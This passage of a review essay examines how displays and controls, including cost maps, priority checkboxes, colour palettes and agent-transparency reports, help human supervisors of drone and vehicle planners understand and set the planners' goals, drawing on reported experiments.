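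In both experiments, participants could read the formula that defined the goal, and the software calculated the cost of every path they drew. The results suggest that cost maps are not much help in optimising a known formula, but they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor could use one to discover that the planner ignores secrecy.

### Several drones on one map

Fuchs and colleagues displayed part of their hierarchy on a drone control station's screen. The map shaded the ground that the four drones would cover and coloured each waypoint white if the drone could reach it and return, yellow if it could get there but not back, and red if it couldn't get there. A weak battery or a strong wind would show up as a gap in the shading beyond a red line.

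Ten people tried to survey a town in five scenarios, one of which had no fault. The paper reports 40 runs, probably excluding the fault-free scenario, and eight of those failed. The experimenters had designed one scenario to be impossible, but six of the ten participants solved it by changing the order of the drones within the search pattern.

Participants rated the shading and the coloured waypoints as the most useful elements, and hardly looked at the causes underneath. Only one noticed that the wind was unusually strong in the "impossible" scenario. Fuchs and colleagues consider this a success because the display let people solve a problem with no more thought than it needed. The result is less encouraging for a supervisor trying to understand a planner, because someone who never opens the lower levels of a display won't find a goal recorded there.

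The participants' favourite remedy was to fly higher, because each camera then covers more ground. Without an altitude limit, they would have kept climbing, "because that always works". Higher flight presumably makes the pictures less detailed, but the display did not show data quality. The map therefore led its users to neglect data quality, as a planner would if its formula had no term for it. Fuchs and colleagues propose adding data quality to the display.

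A later display from the same university had a similar gap. Van Lochem, Borst and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas*, asked ten people to keep drones over distant areas by using other drones to relay their signals. Of 60 runs, 20 were flawless, seven failed and the rest succeeded with penalties for lost contact or drones flying too close together. The map showed each drone's battery level and communication range, but people had great difficulty judging when a relay's battery would run out. When one ran out, every drone that depended on that relay lost contact. Van Lochem and colleagues concluded that the interface needed elements for endurance and for keeping the drones apart.

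Neither study included a group with a conventional display, so Fuchs and colleagues had no comparison for their claim that operators had a "better system understanding". Kilgore and Voshell (2014) also applied ecological design to mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles, and offered strategies for making the automation more transparent.

### Checking automated advice in air traffic control

Borst and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using a display that draws a ring around an aircraft to show the headings and speeds available to it. Triangles inside the ring mark the combinations that would bring it too close to other traffic. All 16 participants had this diagram, and half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft responsible, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The experiment therefore tested only the links between levels of the hierarchy, not the ecological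 display as a whole. The participants were students and staff from Delft University of Technology, and none were professional controllers.

Software advised them how to steer aircraft and carried out its advice after 30 seconds unless they intervened. In some runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, which made its triangle and three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

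The group with the links rejected more of the bad advice, but not significantly more. Only three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all of it, two with the links and one without. Acceptance was a poor measure of understanding because participants often accepted advice just to gain manual control of the aircraft. The experimenters also recorded whether participants identified the fault aloud, and they report that the links significantly improved detection and diagnosis in the complex traffic scenario. In the simpler scenario with a fault, the links made participants respond more slowly and inspect more aircraft, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected.

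Earlier work on industrial plants, which Borst and colleagues review, found a similar trade-off. In an experiment by Burns, operators noticed faults fastest on a display that kept related information fairly separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the most integrated display. The result gives some support to both sides of the argument over the red boundary.

Drawing the limits of safe action may also make a system less able to cope with variability, a concern Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014) raise in *Ecological interface design*, an earlier paper on air traffic control. They propose showing how well each trajectory would withstand random disturbances. This would also be useful on a MiDAS map, where a route just outside the blue boundary looks as acceptable as one far from it, even though a change in the wind could make the closer route unacceptable.

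The controllers' diagram has the same gap as the blue and red boundaries. It shows which headings are safe but leaves people to weigh safety against delay and extra distance. When the software recommends one safe heading over another, the diagram doesn't show how it weighed these factors. In this experiment the software did no such weighing, because the experimenters had scripted its advice.

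## Controls that let operators set the planner's priorities

Controls for a planner's weights could show the trade-offs that the air traffic controllers' diagram left out, because designers have to name each control and give it a starting position. Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that Marquez, who tested cost maps for astronauts, also wanted people to be able to change the cost function and see how the solution changed.

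### Moving a slider between routes A and B

Suppose the supervisor in the two-route example has a slider for the exposure weight, and the planner redraws its route as she moves the slider. The planner still deducts 0.1 point for each percentage point of fuel.

| Exposure weight | Score of route A | Score of route B | Route on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **44** | 42 | A |
| 0.1 | **43** | 42 | A |
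| 0.2 | 42 | 42 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 41 | **42** | B |
| 0.5 | 39 | **42** | B |

The exposure slider starts at zero, so the operator can see immediately that the planner gives no weight to secrecy. When she raises the weight past 0.2, the route on the map changes from A to B. She could work out the fuel weight from this change even if the screen didn't display it, because the two routes tie when the exposure weight is twice the fuel weight. A change at 0.2 therefore means that the fuel weight is 0.1.

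The jump also makes her decision easier, because she doesn't have to work out how many points a minute of exposure is worth. At the switching point, the planner treats one minute of exposure as equal to 2 percentage points of fuel, so she only has to decide whether she would burn more than that to avoid that minute of exposure.

The operator would learn less from an on/off control. If "off" set the exposure weight to 0.05 and "on" set it to 1, route A's score would fall from 43.5 to 34, and the map would change from route A to route B. She would know only that the switching point lay between those two weights, a 20-fold range.

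She also can't use sliders to discover a goal that has no slider. No slider position produces the compromise route C, because a weighted sum never selects it. A slow planner would also make exploring tedious. The one Forest and colleagues tested took 20 to 30 seconds per search, so trying ten positions would take more than three minutes.

### How vehicles bid for tasks in OPS-USERS

Clare and colleagues tested on/off controls in OPS-USERS, their simulated command centre. In an earlier experiment there, the planner had frustrated about 35% of participants, and one complained that its priorities differed from their own.

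The operator supervised four uncrewed vehicles that looked for moving targets: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. When a vehicle found a target, the operator classified it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gave it a priority. The operator also had to approve every missile launch. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe how the software planned everything else:

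1. A central planner works out which tasks the vehicles could carry out and proposes a plan.
2. The operator accepts, changes or rejects it. No new task reaches the vehicles without approval.
3. Each vehicle chooses the tasks that are worth most to it and bids for them.
4. The vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no two vehicles have the same task.

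A bid is the amount by which a task would raise the score of the vehicle's plan:

$$b_v(j) = S(P_v + j) - S(P_v)$$

Here $P_v$ is vehicle $v$'s current plan, $j$ is the task and $S$ is the score. If a boat's plan scores 20 and tracking a certain target would raise it to 26, the boat bids 6. A drone that will pass the target anyway might gain 9, so it would bid 9 and win the task. The vehicles need to exchange only their bids, not their positions, and they can divide ten tasks between four vehicles in less than a second.

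Operators could not assign a task to a particular vehicle. They could see which tasks remained unassigned after the bidding, but not why. If they dragged an unassigned task into the plan and it didn't fit, it popped out again without explanation.

When the central planner found a plan that its formula scored at least 5% higher than the current one, a button turned green and flashed, and an alert sounded. An earlier version used a 10% threshold. If the aircraft in the two-route example were flying route B, the formula would score route A 4.8% higher, just below the 5% threshold, although route A is 7% worse by the supervisor's priorities.

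### Five priorities and three weights

For the experiment, Clare and colleagues wrote a new formula with five quantities that operators could select as priorities.

| Priority | What the vehicles do when it is selected |
|---|---|
| Area coverage | Explore unsearched ground, ignoring the operator's own search tasks and leaving known targets untracked |
| Search and loiter tasks | Search or circle where the operator has told them to |
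| Target tracking | Follow the targets they have found |
| Hostile destruction | Send the armed drone to attack hostile targets |
| Fuel efficiency | Travel more slowly and refuel less often |

A selected quantity had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had 0.05, except for hostile destruction, which dropped to 0 when unselected. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and only tracking is selected, tracking an extra 5% of the targets counts as much as increasing coverage from nothing to the whole area. When two plans are otherwise equal, the small weight makes the planner choose the one that covers more ground.

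Even that small influence was unacceptable for attacks. With a weight of 0.05, the planner would prefer a plan that destroyed a target to an otherwise equal plan that didn't. Clare and colleagues set the weight to zero so that the planner would not plan attacks unless the operator had selected them.

One group of operators used checkboxes to select any combination of the five priorities, while another used option buttons to select one at a time. Neither group could enter a number, because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. The designers chose the values 1.0 and 0.05 after pilot tests so that the vehicles would behave in ways operators would find intuitive.

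The controls therefore listed the goals but didn't show their weights. Operators learned in training that all selected quantities counted equally, but three of the 20 who had controls said the planner seemed to favour some over others. Clare suggests that the automation may have performed poorly or been poorly designed. Another possible reason is that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the available plans cover about the same area but differ widely in tracking, the planner's choice will depend mostly on tracking.

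### Testing the controls on 30 people

The 30 participants were students and researchers, and only one had military experience. Ten used the original fixed formula, ten used the option buttons (single choice) and ten used the checkboxes (multiple choice). Everyone completed two 20-minute missions under rules of engagement, which set the priorities and the conditions for attacking. In one mission, the rules were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones, and they stayed the same throughout. In the other, the rules changed every five minutes.

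| Starting at | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Cover as much area as possible to find targets. Tracking is a low priority. Do not destroy anything. |
| 5 minutes | Search the south-east and south-west. Second priority: track known targets. Do not destroy anything. |
| 10 minutes | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third: destroy hostile targets. |
| 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets. |

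Neither control let operators enter the ranking that applied from the tenth minute. Operators with the single-choice control could select tracking but had to leave out the other two priorities, and those with the multiple-choice control could select all three, but only with equal weight.

| | Fixed formula | Single choice | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, stable rules | 72% | 87% | 84% |
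| Targets found, changing rules | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes, changing rules | 5.8 of 10 | 7.0 of 10 | 5.9 of 10 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, changing rules | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets reclassified correctly, changing rules | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Time spent busy, changing rules | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Confidence (out of 5), stable rules | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
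| Confidence (out of 5), changing rules | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four overall performance measures: area covered, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. But the single-choice group found significantly more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the only goal that mattered much. This suggests that making operators pick one goal works well when their orders contain only one.

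Clare and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. Operators answered questions about the mission in a chat window, and they reclassified unknown targets when messages revealed which were hostile. The multiple-choice group did significantly better than the fixed-formula group on both measures, while the single-choice group did significantly better only on reclassifying. There seem to have been only two questions per mission, so a score of 95% means 19 correct answers out of 20. Neither measure tested whether operators knew what the planner was trying to achieve.

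The controls did not make operators measurably busier. About four minutes into the changing mission, both groups with the controls answered a question in about 9 seconds, while the fixed-formula group took 22. Clare interprets the faster answers as a sign of spare mental capacity.

That comparison may be unfair, because a flaw in the interface gave the fixed-formula group extra work. Their planner kept creating attack tasks during the ten minutes when attacks were forbidden, and the button for refusing a task also changed the target's label from "hostile" to "unknown". Operators could therefore stop the planner from pursuing a goal only by entering false information about the target. All ten pressed the button at least once, and many failed to restore the label when attacks became legal, so Clare left the group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission.

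The flaw can't fully explain the difference in reclassifying, because the fixed-formula group also did worst when the rules were stable and refusing attacks was unnecessary. But the evidence for better situation awareness is weak. Clare counts about 36 statistical tests and calculates that, after correcting for that number, only p-values below 0.0014 should count as significant. Neither result for situation awareness is below that threshold. The tests behind these results also treat each person's two missions as independent, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

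The multiple-choice group rated their own performance higher, and this difference passes the significance threshold. Clare reports that their higher confidence also passes, although the overall test for confidence gave p = 0.002, just above the threshold.

### Frequent changes and broken rules

Single-choice operators changed the planner's priorities an average of 28.3 times in a 20-minute mission, compared with 12.4 times for multiple-choice operators. The difference is still clearly significant after the correction. A single-choice operator who wanted the vehicles to track some targets and search for others had to alternate between the two goals, and each switch cut the other goal's weight to 0.05. Four of the ten single-choice operators complained about this in writing.

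Three single-choice operators broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target during the first ten minutes, and nobody in the other two groups did. To do this, each must have selected hostile destruction and then approved a launch. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching probably made such errors more likely, but acknowledge that inexperience, poor training or the system's design may also be to blame. The difference between three of the ten single-choice operators and none of the ten with checkboxes could be due to chance (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.21).

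### What the checkboxes left hidden

One multiple-choice participant wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making," and described having to trick the planner into doing things. A single-choice participant couldn't understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices.

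The display may have left out good reasons for the planner's choices. For example, a drone that looked idle might have been unable to finish a task before it had to refuel. The panel had a control for fuel efficiency but listed no constraints, such as the need to refuel. Clare later recommended telling operators why a task doesn't fit.

Participants had about 45 minutes to learn the system and knew little about the algorithm. Although the multiple-choice group was more confident in its own work, all three groups reported similar satisfaction with the planner's plans.

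### Seeing the goals, setting them or being reminded of them

Clare and colleagues believe that the controls made the automation more transparent. But besides listing the planner's goals, the controls let operators change them and gave operators a reason to think about their priorities whenever they replanned. The fixed-formula group also differed because its planner used the older formula. Clare and colleagues leave open whether the participants simply chose better weights than the designers had.

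Comparing the two groups that had controls is more informative. The multiple-choice group was more confident and made fewer changes, probably because it could combine goals. Seeing the list can't explain the difference, since both panels listed the same five names.

People can also steer a planner without seeing its weights. In an earlier experiment on the test bed, without priority controls, Cummings, How and colleagues compared nine operators with one person who accepted every plan the software proposed, in effect leaving the planner on its own. The nine changed about 30% of the plans and found up to 50% more targets, just by changing the planner's tasks. They were not typical, because the researchers had chosen them as the only ones of 31 participants who consistently reviewed new plans when prompted.

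The results under changing rules are some evidence that reminding operators of current priorities helps. Participants found an average of 90% of the targets under changing rules and 81% under stable ones (p = 0.005). The fixed-formula group improved the most, from 72% to 90%, although it had no control over the planner's priorities. Being told every five minutes what mattered may have helped participants concentrate. But the first message was an instruction to look for new targets, which is what this measure counts. The two missions also hid the targets in different places, and one set may have been easier to find.

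A better test would give everyone the same five-quantity formula. One group of operators would set the priorities, a second would only watch a panel that replayed another operator's settings, and a third would have no panel but would get regular reminders of the rules. If the watchers understood the planner as well as the operators who set its priorities did, a display would be enough, and designers could avoid the errors that came with constant switching.

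### Judging operators by a formula they have changed

In a study by Forest and colleagues, as Clare and colleagues describe it, participants planned a mission for several drones before it began. Some versions of the interface had sliders for five weights: total target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions emphasised target value and mission time, and the best plans on those measures came from an interface with no control over the weights. This result seems at first to count against weight controls.

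But the participants had also followed their own tolerance for risk, which those two measures ignore. Similarly, if the supervisor in the two-route example raised the exposure weight and got route B, an experimenter using the original formula would give her 42 points instead of 44. The slider would appear to have lowered her score, although the new route suits her better.

With only six participants, the study can't show how much of the difference came from such choices and how much from poor use of the sliders. Participants gave the interface with the most control the highest rating and trusted its solutions more.

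Clare and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the five priorities on the measures they would use to judge operators. This made their comparison fairer, but it can't show whether the controls would help an operator whose goal wasn't on the list.

Bruni and Cummings tried ranking instead of sliders. In their experiment, which Clare describes, people matched Tomahawk missiles to missions. One version of the software let them choose and rank criteria, which it converted into weights. People using this version made plans no better than those made with a more manual tool, but in significantly fewer steps. With a ranking, an operator could also have told the planner to track targets first, save fuel second and destroy hostile targets third, which neither control in OPS-USERS allowed.

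### Delegating a goal or a play

An operator can delegate a particular goal instead of adjusting weights, leaving the software to work out how to achieve it. Operators could already do this in OPS-USERS by right-clicking on an area of the map that they thought needed attention. This created a search task with a priority and a time window, which the vehicles then allocated among themselves.

This control could conflict with the priority panel. If an operator created a search task and then selected only area coverage, the vehicles would ignore the task. The operator might not expect this, because "area coverage" sounds like another way of asking for a search. A warning beside the button, such as "your 2 search tasks will wait", would make the conflict visible.

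Miller and colleagues took delegation further with Playbook, a system in which the operator gives orders by choosing "plays", as a sports coach does. They identified tasks that uncrewed vehicles commonly perform, grouped them into plays and gave the operator a template for each. Clare and colleagues report that this worked in an experiment, but think it may be too restrictive for complex and uncertain missions, because the operator can choose only from prepared plays.

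Plays might suit operators' tactical thinking, because a play could have stages, such as staying hidden until the last photograph and then returning by the fastest route. But the designers would still decide how much fuel the planner may burn to stay hidden, and an operator could pick the play without knowing about that decision. The display would therefore need to list the play's priorities next to its name.

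### A palette for mixing priorities

In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues let people mix a robot's priorities as a painter mixes colours. The screen has a red circle for "quickly", a green one for "stealthily" and a blue one for "safely". Dragging "quickly" into a mixture twice and "stealthily" once produces a command that is two-thirds quick and one-third stealthy, and a pie chart shows the proportions. The map shows all the candidate paths in grey and highlights the one that best matches the mixture.

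They also designed a version with three linked sliders, whose values always add up to the same total. If the sliders stand at 33, 33 and 34, raising the third to 60 lowers the others to 20 each. The user can discover new paths while moving a slider, but the palette can keep several mixtures on screen for comparison.

The software does not choose a path by adding up weighted costs. It gives each path a payoff for each objective, from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. It then finds the path whose payoffs are closest in proportion to the mixture, using a measure called cosine similarity:

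$$\text{similarity} = \frac{h \cdot p}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the list of proportions in the mixture and $p$ is the list of payoffs for a path. Applied to fuel and exposure in the earlier example, the method gives these results for an equal mixture:

| | Fuel payoff | Exposure payoff | Similarity to an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (60% fuel, 10 minutes) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
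| Route B (80% fuel, 0 minutes) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Route C (72% fuel, 6 minutes) | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1** |

The palette would select the compromise route C, which the weighted sum never selects, for any mixture between about 29% and 71% stealth. But the method considers only the proportions of the payoffs, not their amounts. For an equal mixture, it would choose a path with payoffs of 0.5 and 0.5 over one with 0.9 and 0.45, giving up 0.4 on one objective to gain 0.05 on the other. A supervisor who asked for "50% quickly, 50% stealthily" might not want that trade.

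The word "safely" can also mislead supervisors, because the paper uses it in two senses. It usually means keeping away from obstacles, but in the introduction it also means avoiding exposure to threats, which is closer to the later meaning of "stealthily". A supervisor who mixed in some blue to protect the robot from the enemy would get a path that stayed farther from the buildings, which might have hidden it. Shaikh and colleagues report no user study in this paper and compare their designs only by argument. They note that the colours would not work for colour-blind people and that mixing more than three could be ambiguous.

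The colours become more useful once the robot is moving, because its surroundings may change after the person has chosen a mixture. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a display that recalculates the colour of the current path as the robot moves. If an enemy approaches a green, stealthy path, the path becomes more exposed and may turn red. The display keeps a history of these colours. It draws the current path as a dashed line and a new proposal as a solid one, and the person decides whether to switch.

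They propose that the software prompt the person for this decision at regular intervals, when the current path no longer matches the chosen mixture closely enough, or when the new path passes an obstacle on a different side. The person can also pause the robot at any time and send it along the new path.

A slider shows only what the supervisor asked for. If she had set the exposure weight to 0.5 and the enemy switched on a new sensor beside route B while the aircraft was flying it, the slider would still show 0.5. She would see from the changing colour that the route no longer gave her the secrecy she had chosen. Shaikh and Goodrich had planned a user study but not yet run it, so they did not yet know whether people would notice the change in time or find the prompts annoying.

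## Interfaces that report an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts

A path that turns red on the map warns the supervisor that the plan no longer suits her, but doesn't show why, or what will happen if she leaves the plan alone. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory wanted automation to report all of this while it worked. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what the report should contain. Its model, SAT, applies to any "agent", meaning software or a robot that chooses its own actions, such as a mission planner.

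The model has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2** covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities that it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what to expect: the predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

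Each level in Endsley's definition builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result, and could skip the reasoning.

The model puts the current goal in level 1 and trade-offs between alternatives in level 2, where a planner's weights would go. A display could therefore meet the level 1 requirement by repeating the supervisor's instruction back to her.

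### Route A at each level

Here is how a planner might report its recommendation of route A, from the two-route example.

| Level | Report on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: photograph 5 targets. Plan: route A. |
| 2 | Route A covers the same targets as route B and burns less fuel. Exposure: not counted. |
| 3 | Expected result: 5 photographs, 60% of fuel burned, 10 minutes in enemy sensor range. |
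| 3, with uncertainty | Sensor positions are 6 hours old. Time in range could be 4 to 18 minutes. |

The supervisor learns almost nothing new about the planner's goals from the level 1 report. The level 2 report is much more useful, but only because of its last three words. A designer could end it at "burns less fuel", which is true and sounds like a complete reason, but then the supervisor would never learn that the planner gave secrecy no weight.

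At level 3, she could reject route A because of the 10 minutes in sensor range, without knowing the weights. But she could not learn from the forecast that the planner will accept the same exposure the next time it replans. The exposure forecast might also be missing, because a planner that gives exposure no weight does not need to calculate it. Designers would have to add that calculation for the supervisor.

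Uncertainty is harder to report well. Chen and colleagues pointed out that an increase in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although it cuts failures from five in 100 to one. They reviewed the research and found it far from clear, but suggested showing ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities. They also suggested that military displays give the chance of success rather than failure, because people tend to take more risks when they think in terms of losses.

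### An agent that was wrong three times in eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels on people commanding a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display gave basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added forecasts and their uncertainty.

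With each display, the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted its top recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. This is similar to the problem of implicit goals, because a plan could be good by the agent's standards and still be wrong for the mission.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) review this and related experiments in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. They report that participants performed better as the display showed more, and were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels. They also suggest how reasons might help: if an agent reports that its plan depends on three constraints, an operator with newer intelligence may see that one no longer matters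 and tell the agent to ignore it.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment in which an agent helped people defend a base. The basic display mapped the vehicles and the proposed routes. A second version added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in the plan. Participants performed better with the fuller displays.

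The 2018 review describes the steps of the follow-up to Mercado's experiment differently. In its account, every display included reasoning, and the researchers added forecasts and then uncertainty. Performance was best when the display included everything. The two accounts may concern different experiments, but in neither did the researchers add or remove the agent's goal by itself.

One display from this work, a 2016 version by Stowers and others, did show how heavily the agent weighted each factor, according to *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020). It also showed each plan's projected success and whether the information behind that estimate was certain. People made better decisions with this display, but the improvement can't be credited to the weights because they were only one part of it.

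### The robot mule's motivator

Selkowitz and colleagues came closer to varying only a goal. Their experiment, described in the 2018 review, used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The robot chose its actions by weighing competing "motivators", such as completing the mission and staying able to complete later ones. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot on a separate display, which had four versions.

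| Version | What the display added |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's goal, location, resources and surroundings, and its reading of what the squad was doing |
| 2 | The main motivator behind its current action, such as time or resources |
| 3 | Forecasts of its resource use and arrival time |
| 4 | The uncertainty in this information |

Every participant used all four versions, in varying orders. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the screen showed forecasts than they did with version 2, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the first two versions. The effect on understanding was modest, with the choice of display accounting for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement.

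Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report no significant benefit from the step that added the motivator. This isn't a fair test of whether naming a goal is enough, because every version of the display showed the robot's goal. According to the review, every version also showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so the motivator may have added little new information.

The forecasts may also have helped people infer the robot's priorities. If a forecast shows a robot arriving early with very little power left, the robot must be prioritizing speed over conserving resources. People might learn more about a trade-off from its expected results than from an icon for "time".

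### "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"

These results suggest that a fuller report is generally better, or at least does no harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, in which people stop checking automation and accept its mistakes. It found, however, that one more detail could undo the benefit.

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while doing other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader suggested changes of route, some of them wrong. The researchers divided participants into three groups, which received different messages:

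- The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change.
- The second also saw the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead".
- The third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, the map marked possible events on the convoy's current route but gave no information about the suggested route. Participants who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose better routes than those who saw only the recommendation. Participants who also saw how old the information was did about as badly as those who saw only the recommendation.

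Wright and colleagues attribute the poor results to the ambiguity of "1 hour". It was supposed to mean that the report was an hour old, but a busy person could wonder whether the fog would arrive in an hour or last that long. Even someone who read it correctly would have to judge whether the fog had cleared. Including the report's age was sensible, since the original SAT report had recommended warning operators when a weather report was too old to rely on. "Fog reported 1 hour ago, may have cleared" might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test that wording.

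In the second experiment, the map showed information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency overall. Individual differences mattered more. Among participants who received reasons, those who had scored low on a questionnaire measuring their tendency to complacency did better than those who had scored high. It seems that reasons are most useful when the operator has no other way to check the advice, and that some people won't check it anyway.

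All the messages were about conditions along the road, and RoboLeader's goal never changed. These experiments are therefore evidence about reporting reasons, but they can't show what would have happened if RoboLeader had pursued a goal that participants didn't share.

### Asking people what the vehicle is trying to do

Perelman and colleagues tested understanding of goals more directly. They were improving the software soldiers would use to command robotic combat vehicles, and they wanted crews to understand the vehicles' actions, intentions, goals and reasoning at least 25% better.

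The Comparator Display gives each criterion its own column and marks each route's score in it, with better scores higher up. The criteria include fuel use, radio signal quality and avoiding possible roadside bombs. In the test, participants looked at a route on a map marked with threats, with or without the display beside it, and answered multiple-choice questions with four options. All but one participant understood the vehicle's goals and reasoning better with the display.

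This is encouraging, but the display probably made the questions easier for the same reason that pilots did well with the new cockpit labels. A route planned to avoid bombs would normally score highest in the column for avoiding bombs. Without the display, participants had to work out the route's goal by comparing its shape with the threats' positions.

A later version of the display, which Perelman and colleagues use as an illustration, shows where this method of reading a goal from the scores fails. The planner has produced three routes, each serving a single criterion.

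| What the planner was told to optimise | Fuel use | Radio signal | Avoiding bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use | Similar | Worse | Worse |
| Radio signal | Similar | Better | Worse |
| Avoiding bombs | Similar | Better | Best |

The first route looks like a poor choice, and the reason for it isn't obvious because it uses about as much fuel as the others. Only the legend, headed "Route Priorities", shows that the planner was trying to save fuel. The second route has a similar problem, since the third does about as well on radio signal and better on bombs. An operator would need to see both the goals and the scores to conclude that trying to save fuel had gained her almost nothing.

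The display also has a final column for an overall score. The operator can't interpret this score properly without knowing how much each criterion counts, and she had the same difficulty with route A's total of 44.

### What a fuller report costs

Each extra line takes time to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information unless designers offset it, for example by having the computer calculate the forecasts or by combining information in one graphic. The experiments had conflicting results on whether workload rises. The table includes a study by Helldin and colleagues, described in the 2018 review, in which people classified targets using automation that displayed the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors.

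| Effect of the fuller report | Time to decide | Workload | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | No increase | No increase | Higher |
| Stowers and colleagues | Longer | No significant increase | Higher |
| Helldin and colleagues | Longer | Higher | Higher |
| Wright and colleagues (reason without age, first experiment) | No increase | No increase | Lower |

Decisions improved in all four cases. Layout might partly explain the conflicting results on decision time. Mercado and colleagues combined text, map symbols and a pie chart, while the follow-up moved most of the extra information to a separate area below the map. A slower decision is not necessarily worse if the operator spends the extra time finding a mistake.

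Increases in the trust column are not always good. Chen and colleagues said explicitly that transparency shouldn't always raise trust, because people should trust an unreliable agent less once they can see that it is unreliable. Mercado's agent was wrong equally often with every display, so the rise in trust was not an improvement in itself. In Wright's first experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted the agent less than the other two groups did. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two studies of SAT displays, found that trust stopped rising when the display included uncertainty. Designers should want this result if the uncertainty made people suitably cautious.

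Better situation awareness doesn't require more trust. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues applied the SAT model to a planner for missions with several vehicles. Participants had better situation awareness and performed better, but the researchers could not confirm any change in trust. They had designed the planner's reports to support perception, comprehension and projection together, so the result doesn't show which of these levels mattered.

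Kox, van den Boogaard and Turjaka (2024) studied how people reacted when a robot unexpectedly deviated from what they had delegated to it. Trust fell when the robot offered little transparency and stayed level when it offered a lot. Stable trust is useful if the robot has a good reason to deviate. But suppose the drone on route A turned towards the enemy to save fuel and reported this in full. A supervisor who cared about secrecy should trust it less, so a report that kept her trust level would do harm.

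Chen co-authored the experiments by Mercado, Stowers, Wright and Schmitt, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one network of researchers testing their own model. Other groups have since studied the subject. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system.

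Researchers are also paying more attention to the form of a report and less to its length. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2023), in *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*, ask how agents should "speak their minds". *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation for their effects on performance, workload, trust and situation awareness. (Explanations that a planner generates on request come up in the next section.)

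### Moving the report to a quieter time

Miller, who led the work on Playbook, doubts that the workload problem has gone away. He argues that experimenters have rarely tested transparency on people who are already overloaded, and have often measured workload with coarse questionnaires. People introduce automation largely because they are too busy to do the work themselves, so they may be too busy to read an account of its behaviour when they most need one. The account may also fail to reach them in deep space or under radio jamming.

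His answer is to give people much of the information before or after the mission, which he calls displaced transparency. He illustrates it with a reconnaissance flight that the supervisor and the agent plan together:

1. During the first hour, the aircraft flies to the search area.
2. During the second hour, it searches.
3. At the two-hour mark, it stays to monitor a target for another hour if it has found one. Otherwise it flies to its exit point.

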